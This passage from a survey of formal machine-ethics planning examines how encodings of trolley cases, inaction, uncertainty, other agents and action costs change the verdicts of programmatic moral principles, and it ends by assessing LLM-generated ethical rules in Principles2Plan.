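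According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn revised the distinction to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, even if the harm itself isn't useful. On the footbridge, the bystander needs the man to be on the track, and being there kills him, whereas at the switch the bystander needs nothing from the man. A program could approximate this test by checking whether any fact about the victim is a means and also leads to the harm. The modeller would have to write the death as a result of the man's position. In the encoding above, `push` causes the position and the death separately, so the program would find no link between them.

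Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test comes close to Quinn's idea. It removes the whole man, so the push fails the test whether he is encoded with one variable or two.

Quinn's version also counts more acts as direct harm. It includes a soldier's act of throwing himself on a grenade to shield others, because he uses his own body to protect them. Quinn doesn't forbid all such acts, but requires a larger benefit to justify them. A program would need a number for how much larger the benefit must be.

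Self-sacrifice also shows that splitting facts can improve a verdict. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) describes a military drone that can block a missile to protect nearby civilians, but would be destroyed doing so. The paper's double-effect program forbids this because the bad fact "drone destroyed" leads to the good fact "humans safe". If the model had a separate neutral fact for the drone being in the missile's path, the drone's destruction could count as a side effect. Blocking the missile would then be permissible, since the drone already meets the other conditions.

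### Direct effects and chains of events

In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022) argue that pulling the lever could count as intrinsically bad if a model represents it as killing the man directly, as shooting him would.

Whether moving an effect from an event to an action changes the verdict depends on the principle. In Lindner and colleagues' switch model, we can make `pull` kill the man directly and delete the line of `advance` that kills him. None of their six principles then changes its verdict on pulling. The deontological principle still uses the value of 0 entered for `pull`, the outcomes are the same, and the five still survive if the program deletes the man's death.

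The verdict changes under Berreby and colleagues' 2015 rules, which count an act as undesirable if one of its direct effects violates a right. Throwing the switch would directly violate the right to life, so the doctrine of double effect would forbid it.

The criticism is therefore partly unfair to Bonnemains and colleagues, whose work Sarmiento and colleagues cite as an example. In the trolley model from Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier's *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, the decision to move the switch leads to the event "train hits one person", which leads to the death. The designer separately classifies the decision as neutral, and the double-effect program accepts it.

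But their model goes straight from the decision to the collision, so nothing can intervene. Suppose a warning bell sends the man off the side track before the trolley arrives. In a model with a chain of events, he survives, and do-no-harm permits pulling the lever. In a model where pulling the lever kills him directly, he is dead before the bell rings, and do-no-harm forbids pulling the lever.

Splitting an act into a chain of events can also hide a wrong. A gunman fires a bullet, the bullet wounds someone, and the wound kills them. If the modeller writes these as separate events, firing the gun has no direct effect that violates the right to life, so the act is not bad in itself under Berreby and colleagues' 2015 rules. As with the malicious bystander, none of the other double-effect rules applies if the death achieves nothing else, so the program permits the murder. It would forbid the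 same murder if the modeller made death a direct effect of firing.

A complete program would need another rule for this case. A ban on causing death would work, because the program could follow the chain of events to its end, but that ban would also forbid throwing the switch.

### Doing nothing

Lindner and colleagues represent inaction by the empty action ε, and the trolley's advance kills the five people. Bonnemains and colleagues instead make "do nothing" a decision with its own event, "train hits five people". They reason about decisions because an agent can choose not to intervene or to let another agent act.

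We can see what this changes by adding an action called `standBy` to the switch model and making the five deaths its effect. The trolley no longer kills the five in `advance`, and the bystander must either pull the lever or stand by. The program uses ε only when it reruns a plan with an action left out. The table gives the verdicts on not pulling the lever.

| How the model represents inaction | Deontological | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm |
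|---|---|---|---|
| ε, with the trolley killing the five | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| `standBy`, with a value of 0 and the deaths as its effect | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| `standBy`, with a value of −1 and the deaths as its effect | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |

If the program leaves out `standBy`, nothing kills the five, so do-no-harm attributes their deaths to the bystander. Do-no-harm still forbids pulling the lever, so no option is permissible.

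The model with `standBy` misrepresents the causes, because the five would die even if there were no bystander. If the modeller forgot to exclude ε as a real option, the bystander could choose it, neither pulling nor standing by, and all six people would live.

A designer who thinks that failing to rescue people is wrong can't simply give the empty action, ε, a value of −1, because the program adds empty actions to the end of short plans. A deontological check of the extended plan would then forbid pulling the lever too. A better solution is to represent refraining as a named action with no effects and its own moral value. The trolley would still cause the deaths, so do-no-harm would permit refraining, while the deontological verdict would depend on the value assigned to that action.

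That number may be hard to choose. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether an agent that witnesses a lie does something bad by not reacting, and leave the question open. In their trolley models, doing nothing is neutral in itself but still fails double effect, because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved. In the footbridge case, pushing also fails, so their program rates neither option as acceptable.

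### An option that saves everyone

Now suppose the bystander in the original switch case also has an emergency brake:

```
action     brake
             if tram = start, then tram becomes stopped
```

Braking and the new fact `tram = stopped` each have a value of 0. If the bystander brakes at once, all six people live and the total is 6.

| Principle | Pull, no brake available | Pull, brake available | Do nothing, brake available | Brake |
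|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Utilitarian | permissible | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | impermissible | permissible | permissible |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
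| Double effect | permissible | permissible | impermissible | permissible |

Only the utilitarian and Asimovian principles compare a plan with everything else the agent could do, so adding a brake changes their verdicts. The utilitarian principle now forbids pulling the lever, because that has a utility of 4 and using the brake has a utility of 6. The Asimovian principle, which previously forbade every option, now permits using the brake. The do-no-harm principle still permits the bystander to do nothing and let five people die, because it only checks whether leaving out parts of a plan would prevent harm, and an empty plan has no parts to leave out.

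The formal version of double effect has a gap, because it still permits the bystander to kill one man when nobody has to die. One traditional formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia says that an agent who can achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. The encyclopedia also discusses a requirement to minimize foreseen harm, and reports Michael Walzer's argument that agents must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to minimize that harm.

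A sixth condition could require that no other plan reach the same goal with less harm. It would make double effect much harder to check, because the program would have to search for other plans, as it does for the Asimovian principle.

A small added detail can also change the Asimovian result. If braking breaks the trolley's axle and the designer counts this as a harm of −1, braking becomes impermissible because the bystander could have avoided the damage. Once again no option is permissible, although braking would save everyone and damage only an axle. The utilitarian principle permits braking because it still has the highest total, 5.

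Leaving out an option can therefore make a utilitarian program too lenient. If the brake isn't in the model, the program classifies killing the one man as permissible, and its output doesn't show that a better option existed.

### When the run ends

The utilitarian and harm-based principles depend only on the final state, so their verdicts can change with when the run ends. Suppose the side track slows the trolley and it breaks the man's leg instead of killing him, and the leg heals at time 3. If an injury has a value of −1 and being well has a value of 1, his condition counts as −1 when the run ends before time 3 and as 1 when it ends later.

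| Model | Total if pulled | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm | Asimovian | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends before the leg heals | 4 | permissible | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Run ends after the leg heals | 6 | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| The same, with a permanent fact "the man was injured" worth −1 | 5 | permissible | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |

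If a run continues for too long, even a difference in deaths between the options can disappear. If the modeller adds an event a hundred steps later in which everyone still alive dies of old age, the total in the original switch case is −6 whatever the bystander does. The utilitarian, do-no-harm and Asimovian principles then permit both pulling and doing nothing. Double effect forbids both because the total is below zero.

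Adding permanent facts that record whom the trolley killed would restore the original verdicts, except under double effect. But a fact that is either true or false doesn't record how long an injury lasted or whether it happened twice. Recording either would require a counter or more facts.

An older proposal builds the choice of time into the rules. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) define two kinds of constraint on a condition C:

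- `dont-disturb(C)`: if C holds at the start, it must hold after every action.
- `restore(C)`: if C holds at the start, it must hold at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false.

The first overrides the agent's orders, while the second gives way to them. For example, a software agent told to free disk space must never delete a file that has no backup, even if it can't free enough space otherwise. But it may decompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards.

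Before the planner adds an action, it checks the action's effects against the `dont-disturb` constraints. If an effect conflicts with a constraint, the planner can ignore the effect if it was already true at the start, make sure the condition that triggers it is false, or make it harmless, for instance by backing up a file before deleting it. Otherwise, the planner must reject the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

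With the broken leg, `dont-disturb` would forbid even a temporary injury to the man, while `restore` would allow one that heals. However, Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the only cause of change, so they attribute any difference from the initial state to the agent. If we applied their rules unchanged to a world with a runaway trolley, a bystander who did nothing could be blamed for the five deaths.

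In their own setting, an agent that does nothing can't break either rule. They consider extending the rules to require the agent to prevent harm by other people, but warn that it might then neglect useful work to keep checking for danger.

They also considered expressing the constraints in a general temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold at different times, but thought the computation would be intractable. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) returns to this idea with a simple temporal language for an agent's values and goals. It compares plans by which values they promote and how many. In this language, "nobody is ever injured" and "nobody is injured at the end" are different values, so the designer doesn't need an extra fact to record that an injury happened.

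### Can the model be free of ethics?

Berreby and colleagues wanted an "ethics-free" factual model so that the same moral rules could apply to many stories. Keeping the facts separate also makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who objects to the verdict on the split footbridge model can point to the line that changed it. Bonnemains and colleagues similarly say of their own approach that formalization shows more precisely where the subjectivity is, though it doesn't remove it.

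Some of the choices also have correct answers, so a designer can settle them without taking a moral position. One example is whether there is a brake. The five would die even if there were no bystander, so a model in which standing by kills them is wrong.

But two encodings can both fit the story and still lead to opposite verdicts, as with the one- and two-variable encodings of the footbridge and the fine and coarse encodings of the switch. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) similarly conclude that because causation is relative to a model, the modeller has to justify the choice of variables.

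What a model leaves out can also change the verdict. Bonnemains and colleagues include only facts that the agent's decision changes. This seemingly neutral rule would exclude a promise the bystander had made to protect the man on the side track, because the bystander's decision now doesn't change the fact that the promise was made. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of a compulsory vaccine. The moral question changes if many people are allergic to it, and changes again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. A model without variables for allergy and ethnicity can't represent either problem.

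Moral judgments can also enter the factual description unnoticed. In one version of the footbridge case, Bonnemains and colleagues list "not become a murderer" among the good facts that result from doing nothing, though the word "murderer" already implies that pushing the man is wrong. Under one of their two methods for comparing sets of facts, saving five people is then no longer clearly better, and the utilitarian program returns no verdict.

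People may do something similar when they describe intentions. Joshua Knobe's research, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone might say that a bystander who diverts a trolley to save a rare wildflower intends the workman's death, but that one who diverts it to save five people only foresees it. A modeller with the same tendency could combine the man's position and his death in the footbridge case, separate them in the switch case, and think both descriptions were purely factual.

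The factual model can therefore be free of moral terms without being morally neutral. The deontological principle avoids most of these problems only because its moral content is in the numbers assigned to the actions. Keeping the factual model separate from the principle is still useful, since it lets a researcher vary the description while holding the principle fixed. When the verdict changes between two accurate descriptions, as it does on the footbridge when `push` has a value of 0, the principle alone hasn't settled the case, and the designer needs a moral reason to prefer one description.

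## How are uncertainty, ignorance and other agents added?

In most of the models so far, every action has one certain result, the agent knows the complete state, and other people appear only as events, if at all. For example, the bystander is sure that the lever works, can see who is on each track, and is the only person making a choice. Researchers have relaxed all three assumptions, though usually one at a time, and each change requires the designer to specify more.

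### Looking back from each outcome

The usual way to handle uncertain outcomes is to calculate expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This puts every outcome on a single scale. Kolker and colleagues object that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which doesn't match most people's intuitions.

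In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) adapted a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In hypothetical retrospection, the agent imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether it would have reason to regret its choice, given what it knew at the time.

Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss, where heads wins a holiday in Hawaii and tails wins nothing. Someone who loses the toss has no reason to regret choosing it, because an even chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple. Taking the apple would give them a reason for regret, so the procedure recommends the toss.

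In the program, each possible outcome of each action provides an argument that the action was acceptable. An argument from one action's outcome attacks an argument from another's if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did the second outcome violate a moral principle that the first didn't?
2. Was the second action more likely to violate that principle in the first place?

For the utilitarian principle, the questions become whether the first outcome had higher utility and whether the first action had higher expected utility. The second question helps show whether a bad outcome came from a bad choice or from bad luck. For each action, the program then adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that no argument attacks, and it chooses the action with the highest total.

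Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an imaginary library system. A student starts revising the night before an exam, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending the book would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%. But it would misuse the other students' data, and there is a 5% chance that they would find out. The table gives the program's choices and the expected utilities that follow from these probabilities.

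| Moral input | Recommend | Say nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | say nothing |
| Discovery is immeasurably worse than failing | no single total | no single total | say nothing |
| Passing is worth 1, and a rule forbids misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | say nothing |

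In the last row, recommending the book breaks the rule in every outcome, so all its outcomes are attacked and it scores 0. Saying nothing is regrettable only if the student fails, which has a probability of 70%, so it scores 0.3 and is preferred.

The fourth row uses what Kolker and colleagues call utility classes. Nothing in a lower class can outweigh anything in a higher one, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many apples are worth a holiday. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that this works badly when probabilities are very small, because the program would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of the holiday.

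The designer now has to list the possible outcomes and say how likely each one is. The program also accepts words such as "probable", which it treats as 75%, plus or minus 12 percentage points. A decision can depend on a small difference in these probabilities. In the third row, if the chance of discovery were 4% instead of 5%, recommending the book would have an expected utility of 0.34, and the program would recommend it.

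### Stealing the insulin

The 2023 program evaluates single actions, and the designer specifies their outcomes. In 2025 Kolker and colleagues extended the method to sequences of actions, using the case of Hal, the diabetic who could take insulin from his neighbour, Carla.

Their model is based on the Markov decision process, a standard model for planning under chance. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent can't know in advance which states it will reach, so instead of a fixed plan it needs a policy, which specifies an action for every state and time step. Kolker and colleagues add moral theories and call the result a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process:

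⟨S, A, P, s₀, H, M, C, L⟩

The first five parts are the states, the actions, the probabilities, the initial state and the number of steps. M is a set of moral theories, and L ranks them, with ties allowed. C contains the "moral considerations", which specify what each theory tracks and how to combine it across uncertain outcomes. A utilitarian theory tracks numbers and averages them. An absolute rule against stealing tracks only whether a theft occurs, and any chance of one counts as a violation.

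These are the outcomes of stealing the insulin at once and of waiting two hours for Hal's regular delivery, if each death counts as −10:

| Choice | Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Steal | only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Steal | only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Steal | both die | 0.10 | −20 |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | −10 |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 |
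| Wait | both live | 0.16 | 0 |

The expected utilities are:

steal: 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.10 × (−20) = −5

wait: 0.60 × (−10) + 0.24 × (−10) = −8.4

A utilitarian program therefore recommends stealing, while the absolute rule recommends waiting. If the designer ranks one theory above the other, the method selects the policy that the higher-ranked theory favors, because it ignores attacks on that policy.

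If the two theories rank equally, the program compares each policy's probability of regret. For stealing, the probability is 1, because every outcome breaks the rule and waiting would have avoided this. Waiting is regrettable whenever Hal dies, because stealing might have saved him and had the better expected utility. The probability of this is 0.84, so the program recommends waiting.

This means equal ranking favours waiting. Stealing scores 1 however much good it does, and waiting can never score more than 1. Even if waiting were certain to kill Hal, or a thousand people, the two policies would only tie.

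The score also depends on how the program counts attacks. The scores of 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing count each theory at most once per outcome, but the formula Kolker and colleagues print counts every attack. Under that formula, stealing would score 3, because three outcomes of waiting attack each outcome of stealing. Waiting would still score 0.84, because only one outcome of stealing, the one where both live, attacks it. But if the designer split that outcome into four versions, according to how Carla reacts to the theft, waiting would score 3.36 and the program would recommend stealing. Counting each theory once avoids this.

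### A longer version of the case

Kolker and colleagues evaluated the full method on a more detailed version of the story. The delivery is 200 minutes away, each step lasts ten minutes, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin. If he waits throughout, his chance of survival is about one in 91 million. He can instead go to Carla's house and then search for the insulin. Going there carries a 20% chance that someone catches him and forces him to wait. He can also leave a large sum of money, which has a 70% chance of covering the cost, or a small sum, which has a 10% chance. Carla has a 10% chance of dying at each step without her insulin.

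The program first searches for policies to which no alternative is better on one consideration and at least as good on all the others. It then compares these policies by how much regret they risk. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

| Theories | Recommendation | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Regret score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
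| Hal above Carla | steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Carla above Hal | wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing, all equal | steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing without compensation | steal and leave the large sum | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the regret in the first row comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway. Their rules make this explanation unlikely, because the program picks the same policy when Hal's theory ranks first. No other policy gave him better prospects, so his death would be bad luck. The score of 0.109 is much closer to Carla's chance of dying, about 0.11 if her death counts as −10.

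The other scores fit this reading. Adding the rule against stealing raises the score by 0.128, which suggests that Hal gets as far as stealing in about 13% of outcomes. With the large sum, 30% of those thefts go uncompensated, which adds 0.038 to 0.109 and gives the 0.147 in the last row. (The published table ranks Carla's theory below the other two in this run, but the score fits equal ranks.)

These numbers are also why the rule against stealing no longer prevails. In the short version, Hal always succeeds in stealing, so every outcome breaks the rule. In the long version, he usually dies or gets caught first. The method counts only completed thefts, so an attempted theft counts less against the policy when it is less likely to succeed.

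A further weakness is that the second question covers only whether an action had better prospects, not how much better. Suppose that in the two-hour version, with separate and equally ranked theories for Hal and Carla, stealing raised Hal's chance of survival only from 16% to 17% but still gave Carla a 25% chance of dying. Waiting would be regrettable in the 84% of outcomes where Hal dies, and stealing in the 25% where Carla dies, so the method would recommend stealing. But the expected utilities sum to −10.8 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting, and waiting seems the better answer.

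The evaluation could not reveal this kind of problem, because it covered one story and compared the results only with the researchers' own intuitions. It mainly shows that the program runs and that its recommendations change with the ranking. The search examined at least 243 of the model's 286 combinations of state and time, and each run took 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop. The method compares every possible history of a policy, and there can be exponentially many, so Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

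They also extended the model to agents with ordinary goals and costs. A program that invests a company's money could keep funding good causes until the company went bankrupt. The designer therefore sets a budget, and the program discards any policy whose expected cost exceeds it. Among the remaining policies, it minimizes regret first and cost second.

### What the agent doesn't know

Hal's probabilities concern what will happen next, but he always knows his current state. An agent may also be uncertain about its current state. *Epistemic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus* (Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by building on a version of the situation calculus that also represents knowledge. The situation calculus is a logic in which a situation is a history of actions.

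A relation K(s′, s) represents the agent's ignorance. It means that in situation s, the agent considers s′ possible. The agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation it considers possible. A sensing action leaves the world as it is but removes the possibilities that conflict with what the agent observes.

In one scenario, a self-driving car detects a pedestrian ahead and can't stop in time. It can go straight on, which will kill the pedestrian, or swerve left into a side road. Two people are crossing the side road, but the car doesn't know this. It can also look left before deciding.

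Suppose the car does not know whether the side road is empty or has two people on it. Swerving would kill nobody in the first case and two people in the second. If two people are there, looking left removes the possibility that the road is empty, so the car then knows that swerving will kill them and goes straight on. If the road is empty, looking removes the other possibility and the car swerves.

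The earlier planning models can't represent the value of looking, because their programs start with the complete state and an action that only provides information can never improve a plan. They would also evaluate a car that swerved without looking as if it had information about the two people.

Pagnucco and colleagues define two outcome-based principles. One compares only the final outcomes that achieve the goal, and the other considers every sequence of actions that leads to the goal. They also define a duty-based principle, which gives priority to actions that fulfil a known duty. As before, the designer supplies a function that rates how good each outcome is, but must also specify what the agent considers possible at the start and what each sensing action reveals. If the designer left out the possibility of people on the side road, the car would treat that road as empty and swerve without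 looking.

The relation K lists possibilities but not their probabilities. If the car had no time to look, knowing that the side road held either nobody or two people would not be enough to determine what it should do. Swerving would be worse than going straight in the worst case but better in the best case.

### Values about a whole course of events

The same choice between best and worst cases arises when an agent doesn't know what other agents will do. A research group in Toulouse has studied this choice using linear temporal logic, whose four main operators are `G` ("always from now on"), `F` ("at some point"), `X` ("in the next state") and `U` ("until").

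Their first paper, *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, models only one agent. The designer writes each value as a formula. For example, `G ¬injured` means that nobody is ever injured. Formulas can also specify how events should follow each other, for example that in cold weather the robot must close an outside door immediately after opening it.

The designer sorts the values into ranks. To compare two plans, the program finds the highest rank at which they satisfy different values. One plan is better if, at that rank, it satisfies every value the other does and more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other doesn't, the program can't compare them. An alternative version counts the satisfied values at each rank, so any two plans are comparable.

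The agent's own goals form another set of formulas, and a number called the degree of morality determines where this set goes in the ranking. In the paper's example, someone is in the way of a hospital robot delivering blood. The robot has two goals, to arrive and to arrive without delay. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying, and dangerous near an operating theatre.

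| Ranking, from highest to lowest | In a corridor | Near an operating theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, not annoying people, the robot's goals | ask | ask |
| Safety, the robot's goals, not annoying people | horn | ask |
| The robot's goals, safety, not annoying people | horn | horn |

The second ranking would suit an urgent delivery. The paper recommends excluding the third, so that goals can never override safety.

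Values in this language are either satisfied or violated, so values that come in degrees are awkward to represent. Suppose a designer models the switch case with two equally ranked values, "the man never dies" and "the five never die". Pulling the lever and doing nothing each satisfy one value and violate the other. The two plans are incomparable under the first method and tie under the second, whether there are five people on the main track or five hundred. With a separate value for each person, counting satisfied values gives 5 for pulling the lever and 1 for doing nothing.

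Comparing two finished plans takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any better plan up to a given length exists is PSPACE-complete, as is the utilitarian check of Lindner and colleagues.

### When other agents choose too

In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi, Lorini and Parker extend the framework to several agents who act at the same time. If a central planner controls all of them, it can compare joint plans as before, because each joint plan leads to a single history. An agent that controls only its own actions has a harder task, since its plan may lead to many histories.

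Their example is a childcare robot, Rob, with toys to share between Adam and Beth. Rob has three values, in order of priority: each child should end up with at least one toy, nobody should ever take a toy from someone else, and the children should end up with the same number. With two toys, Rob can satisfy all three values by giving one to each child. With one toy, the best Rob can do is give it to one child. If equality came first instead, Rob would keep the toy, because both children would then have none.

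So far the children do nothing. Once they can act, Rob needs a way to judge a plan without knowing their plans. Grandi and colleagues first consider judging each plan by its worst or best possible outcome.

The pessimistic method can't choose between plans here because they all have the same worst case. A move fails if somebody else tries to take the same toy from the same person at the same moment, so Adam could block everything Rob tries while Beth takes toys and violates as many values as possible.

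The optimistic method at least rejects plans in which Rob takes a toy from a child, since those violate a value even in the best case. But it fails in another example, where several agents share the task of emptying a bin. In the best case, someone else empties it, so an optimistic agent sees no difference between emptying the bin and doing nothing.

Grandi and colleagues therefore add two kinds of anticipated blame:

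- An agent is passively blameworthy for violating a value if the others might act in such a way that its plan leads to a violation, when a different plan of its own would have prevented it.
- An agent is actively blameworthy if its plan guarantees a violation whatever the others do, although the violation was avoidable at the start.

An agent that leaves the bin alone is passively blameworthy, because the others might leave it too, while an agent that empties it can't be blameworthy. In the example of the two factories that pollute a village's water, both agents passed the do-no-harm check when each treated the other's production as an exogenous event. Under these definitions, each agent is actively and passively blameworthy for starting production, because its own wastewater is enough to shut down the village's treatment plant and both could have stayed idle.

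Passive blame is a demanding standard, however. Suppose Rob gives one toy to each child, and Adam then takes Beth's. Rob could have blocked Adam by reaching for the same toy at the same moment. The definition therefore makes Rob's fair plan passively blameworthy for leaving Beth without a toy, even though he could not have known what Adam would do. One possible course of action by the others is enough for blame, however unlikely it is, because the model contains no probabilities.

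Grandi and colleagues don't combine these forms of blame into a rule for choosing a plan, so the designer has to decide how much each should count. The designer also has to list what every agent can do, state what happens when their actions conflict, and set how many steps ahead to look. The computation is also harder. Comparing two joint plans takes polynomial time, but comparing two individual plans by their best or worst cases is PSPACE-complete, and so is checking whether an agent is blameworthy.

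In the model, all agents share the same ranked values and have perfect information, and the result of every action is certain. If Rob might drop a toy, or couldn't see which child was holding one, the designer would have to add probabilities and sensing actions.

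## Who writes and checks the encoding?

Every extension of a model, such as adding probabilities or more agents, gives the designer more to write down. In almost all the models so far, a researcher wrote each line by hand.

Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2020), in *Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, work through a case small enough to show the whole job. A self-driving car has to take its passengers from their house to a hospital as fast as possible. The highway is faster than the side road, but the car must show an ID at a toll to use it. If it shows its own ID, A, it gets a fine. If it shows another ID, B, it avoids the fine by lying. In words, the encoding is:

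```
variables  at:          house, sideroad, toll, highway or hospital
           barrier:     open or closed
           fine:        true or false
           lied:        true or false
           tookHighway: true or false

actions    drive one stretch of road
             from toll to highway only if barrier = open,
             and then tookHighway becomes true
           showA, possible only at the toll with barrier = closed
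             barrier becomes open
             fine becomes true
           showB, possible only at the toll with barrier = closed
             barrier becomes open
             lied becomes true

start      at = house, barrier = closed, all others false
goal       at = hospital

values     at = hospital: 10     tookHighway: 5
           fine:          -6     lied:       -2
rule       never lie
```

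Much of the encoding isn't in the story. The designer had to decide that a fine is three times as bad as a lie. The passengers want to arrive quickly, but no variable records time, so the designer gave the highway a value of 5. Without that value, a planner that minimizes the number of actions would choose the slow road, which needs two actions rather than the highway's four.

The case has 80 possible states, and the car can reach ten of them, so a person can still check them all. Larger models soon have too many states for that. *Generating Domain Models for Automated Planning from Natural Language Descriptions* describes writing planning models by hand as complex and error-prone, and even short published models contain mistakes. Moral rules also depend on context. An unauthorised shortcut may be right for a passenger who needs urgent treatment and wrong for one on a day out, so a designer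 can't simply copy the rules from one case to the next.

Researchers testing a formalism usually need only a few cases. With the trolley problem, they also know in advance which verdict they expect, so they can easily adjust the encoding until it produces that verdict.

### When a moral rule becomes a price

The car has three ways to reach the hospital. The costs in the third column belong to a second encoding, explained below.

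| Plan | Total value | Total cost | Lies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | 10 | 5 | no |
| Highway with ID A | 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 | 6 | no |
| Highway with ID B | 10 + 5 − 2 = 13 | 2 | yes |

The plan with the highest total breaks the rule against lying. Jedwabny and colleagues keep values and rules separate, so a designer can enforce the rule, which makes the side road the car's best remaining option. The code fragment they show for values wouldn't reliably find the best plan, because it compares actions one at a time. Both roads score 0 at the first step, so the program could just as easily take the side road.

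*Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021) expresses such considerations in a single format, the "ethical rule". It attaches features such as dishonesty to plans and lets the designer say which features matter more. The rules become soft goals, which a planner tries to achieve but may miss. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Jedwabny extended PDDL with ethical constructs, called the result PDDL-Ethical, and presented a way to translate it into ordinary PDDL with action costs. A planner that minimises cost can then take the rules into account without being modified.

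We can write the hospital case this way by assigning costs of 2 to showing ID B, 6 to showing ID A and 5 to taking the side road. The plan with the lowest total cost is then to lie. The cost of the side road replaces the reward for the highway, because action costs in PDDL can't be negative. If they could, a planner might lower the total forever by repeating a rewarded action.

"Never lie" has now become a penalty of 2 for lying. Raising that penalty above 5 makes the car take the side road, but only while the other penalties stay the same. If the delay has a penalty of 50 because a passenger is bleeding badly, and the fine has a penalty of 60, the car lies whenever the penalty for lying is below 50. Sometimes a designer wants this flexibility, as with the unauthorised shortcut, but an absolute prohibition would rule out lying however large the other penalties were.

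Ranks are also hard to preserve when violations are given costs. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* compares plans one rank at a time, so no number of minor violations can outweigh a major one. Adding up costs can break this ordering. If a plan can contain at most nine violations at each of five ranks, costs of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 keep the ranks in order. But if the car can lie at every toll on a long journey, ten lies at the lowest rank cost as much as one violation at the next, and no fixed set of costs can prevent this for journeys of unlimited length.

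A prohibition can also leave the planner without a plan, so the operator learns that something is wrong. Suppose the side road is closed and the car has only the false ID. If lying has a cost instead of being prohibited, the planner returns the plan to lie, with a total cost of 2. The operator can't tell from that total that every available plan was dishonest.

Costs also don't show whether a harm was a means to an end, so a designer who wants to forbid only the push has to add a cost to `push` by hand.

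### Language models as authors of the rules

Zhong, Song and Pagnucco have tried giving part of the work to a language model. Their *Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (2026), which their research group summarises on its web page *Machine Ethics*, describes a pipeline from broad principles to action costs. They built an interface for it in *Principles2Plan*, a prototype from December 2025. The work proceeds in four steps:

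1. A person uploads the planning problem in PDDL, describes the initial state and any assumptions, and names broad principles such as privacy or beneficence (doing good).
2. The language model proposes rules in English, each with good or bad ethical features and an explanation. The person adds, removes or rewrites rules, and rates the significance of each feature from 1 to 5.
3. The language model turns the rules into PDDL-Ethical code, which the person checks against the English version.
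4. The program translates the code into action costs and runs the Fast Downward planner. It displays the resulting plan next to the one the planner finds without the rules.

The person still supplies the variables, actions and effects, and these limit which rules the language model can usefully propose. In the hospital case, the encoding could not express a privacy rule about who learns of the journey, because no variable records who sees the ID.

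Zhong and colleagues tested the pipeline on nine scenarios in three domains, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The generated rules had an average Sentence-BERT similarity of 0.82, and code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits".

Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. Two sentences on the same subject can score highly even if they give opposite instructions, such as "the car must show its own ID" and "the car must not show its own ID". The score therefore doesn't establish that a rule is right. Successful code generation doesn't establish that the code expresses the rule either, because code that attached dishonesty to `showA` instead of `showB` could run without errors and make the car lie.

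The two figures also do not measure whether the final plans were morally better or whether users noticed bad rules. The model dates from January 2025. Repeating the test with one of the much stronger models now available would probably give higher scores, but it would not answer either question.

*Principles2Plan* assumes that the users who check its output know PDDL and PDDL-Ethical, but acknowledges that many of its intended users, such as experts in care or rescue work, probably don't. Without that knowledge, they can judge the English rules in the second step but not the code in the third.

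### Generating the factual model

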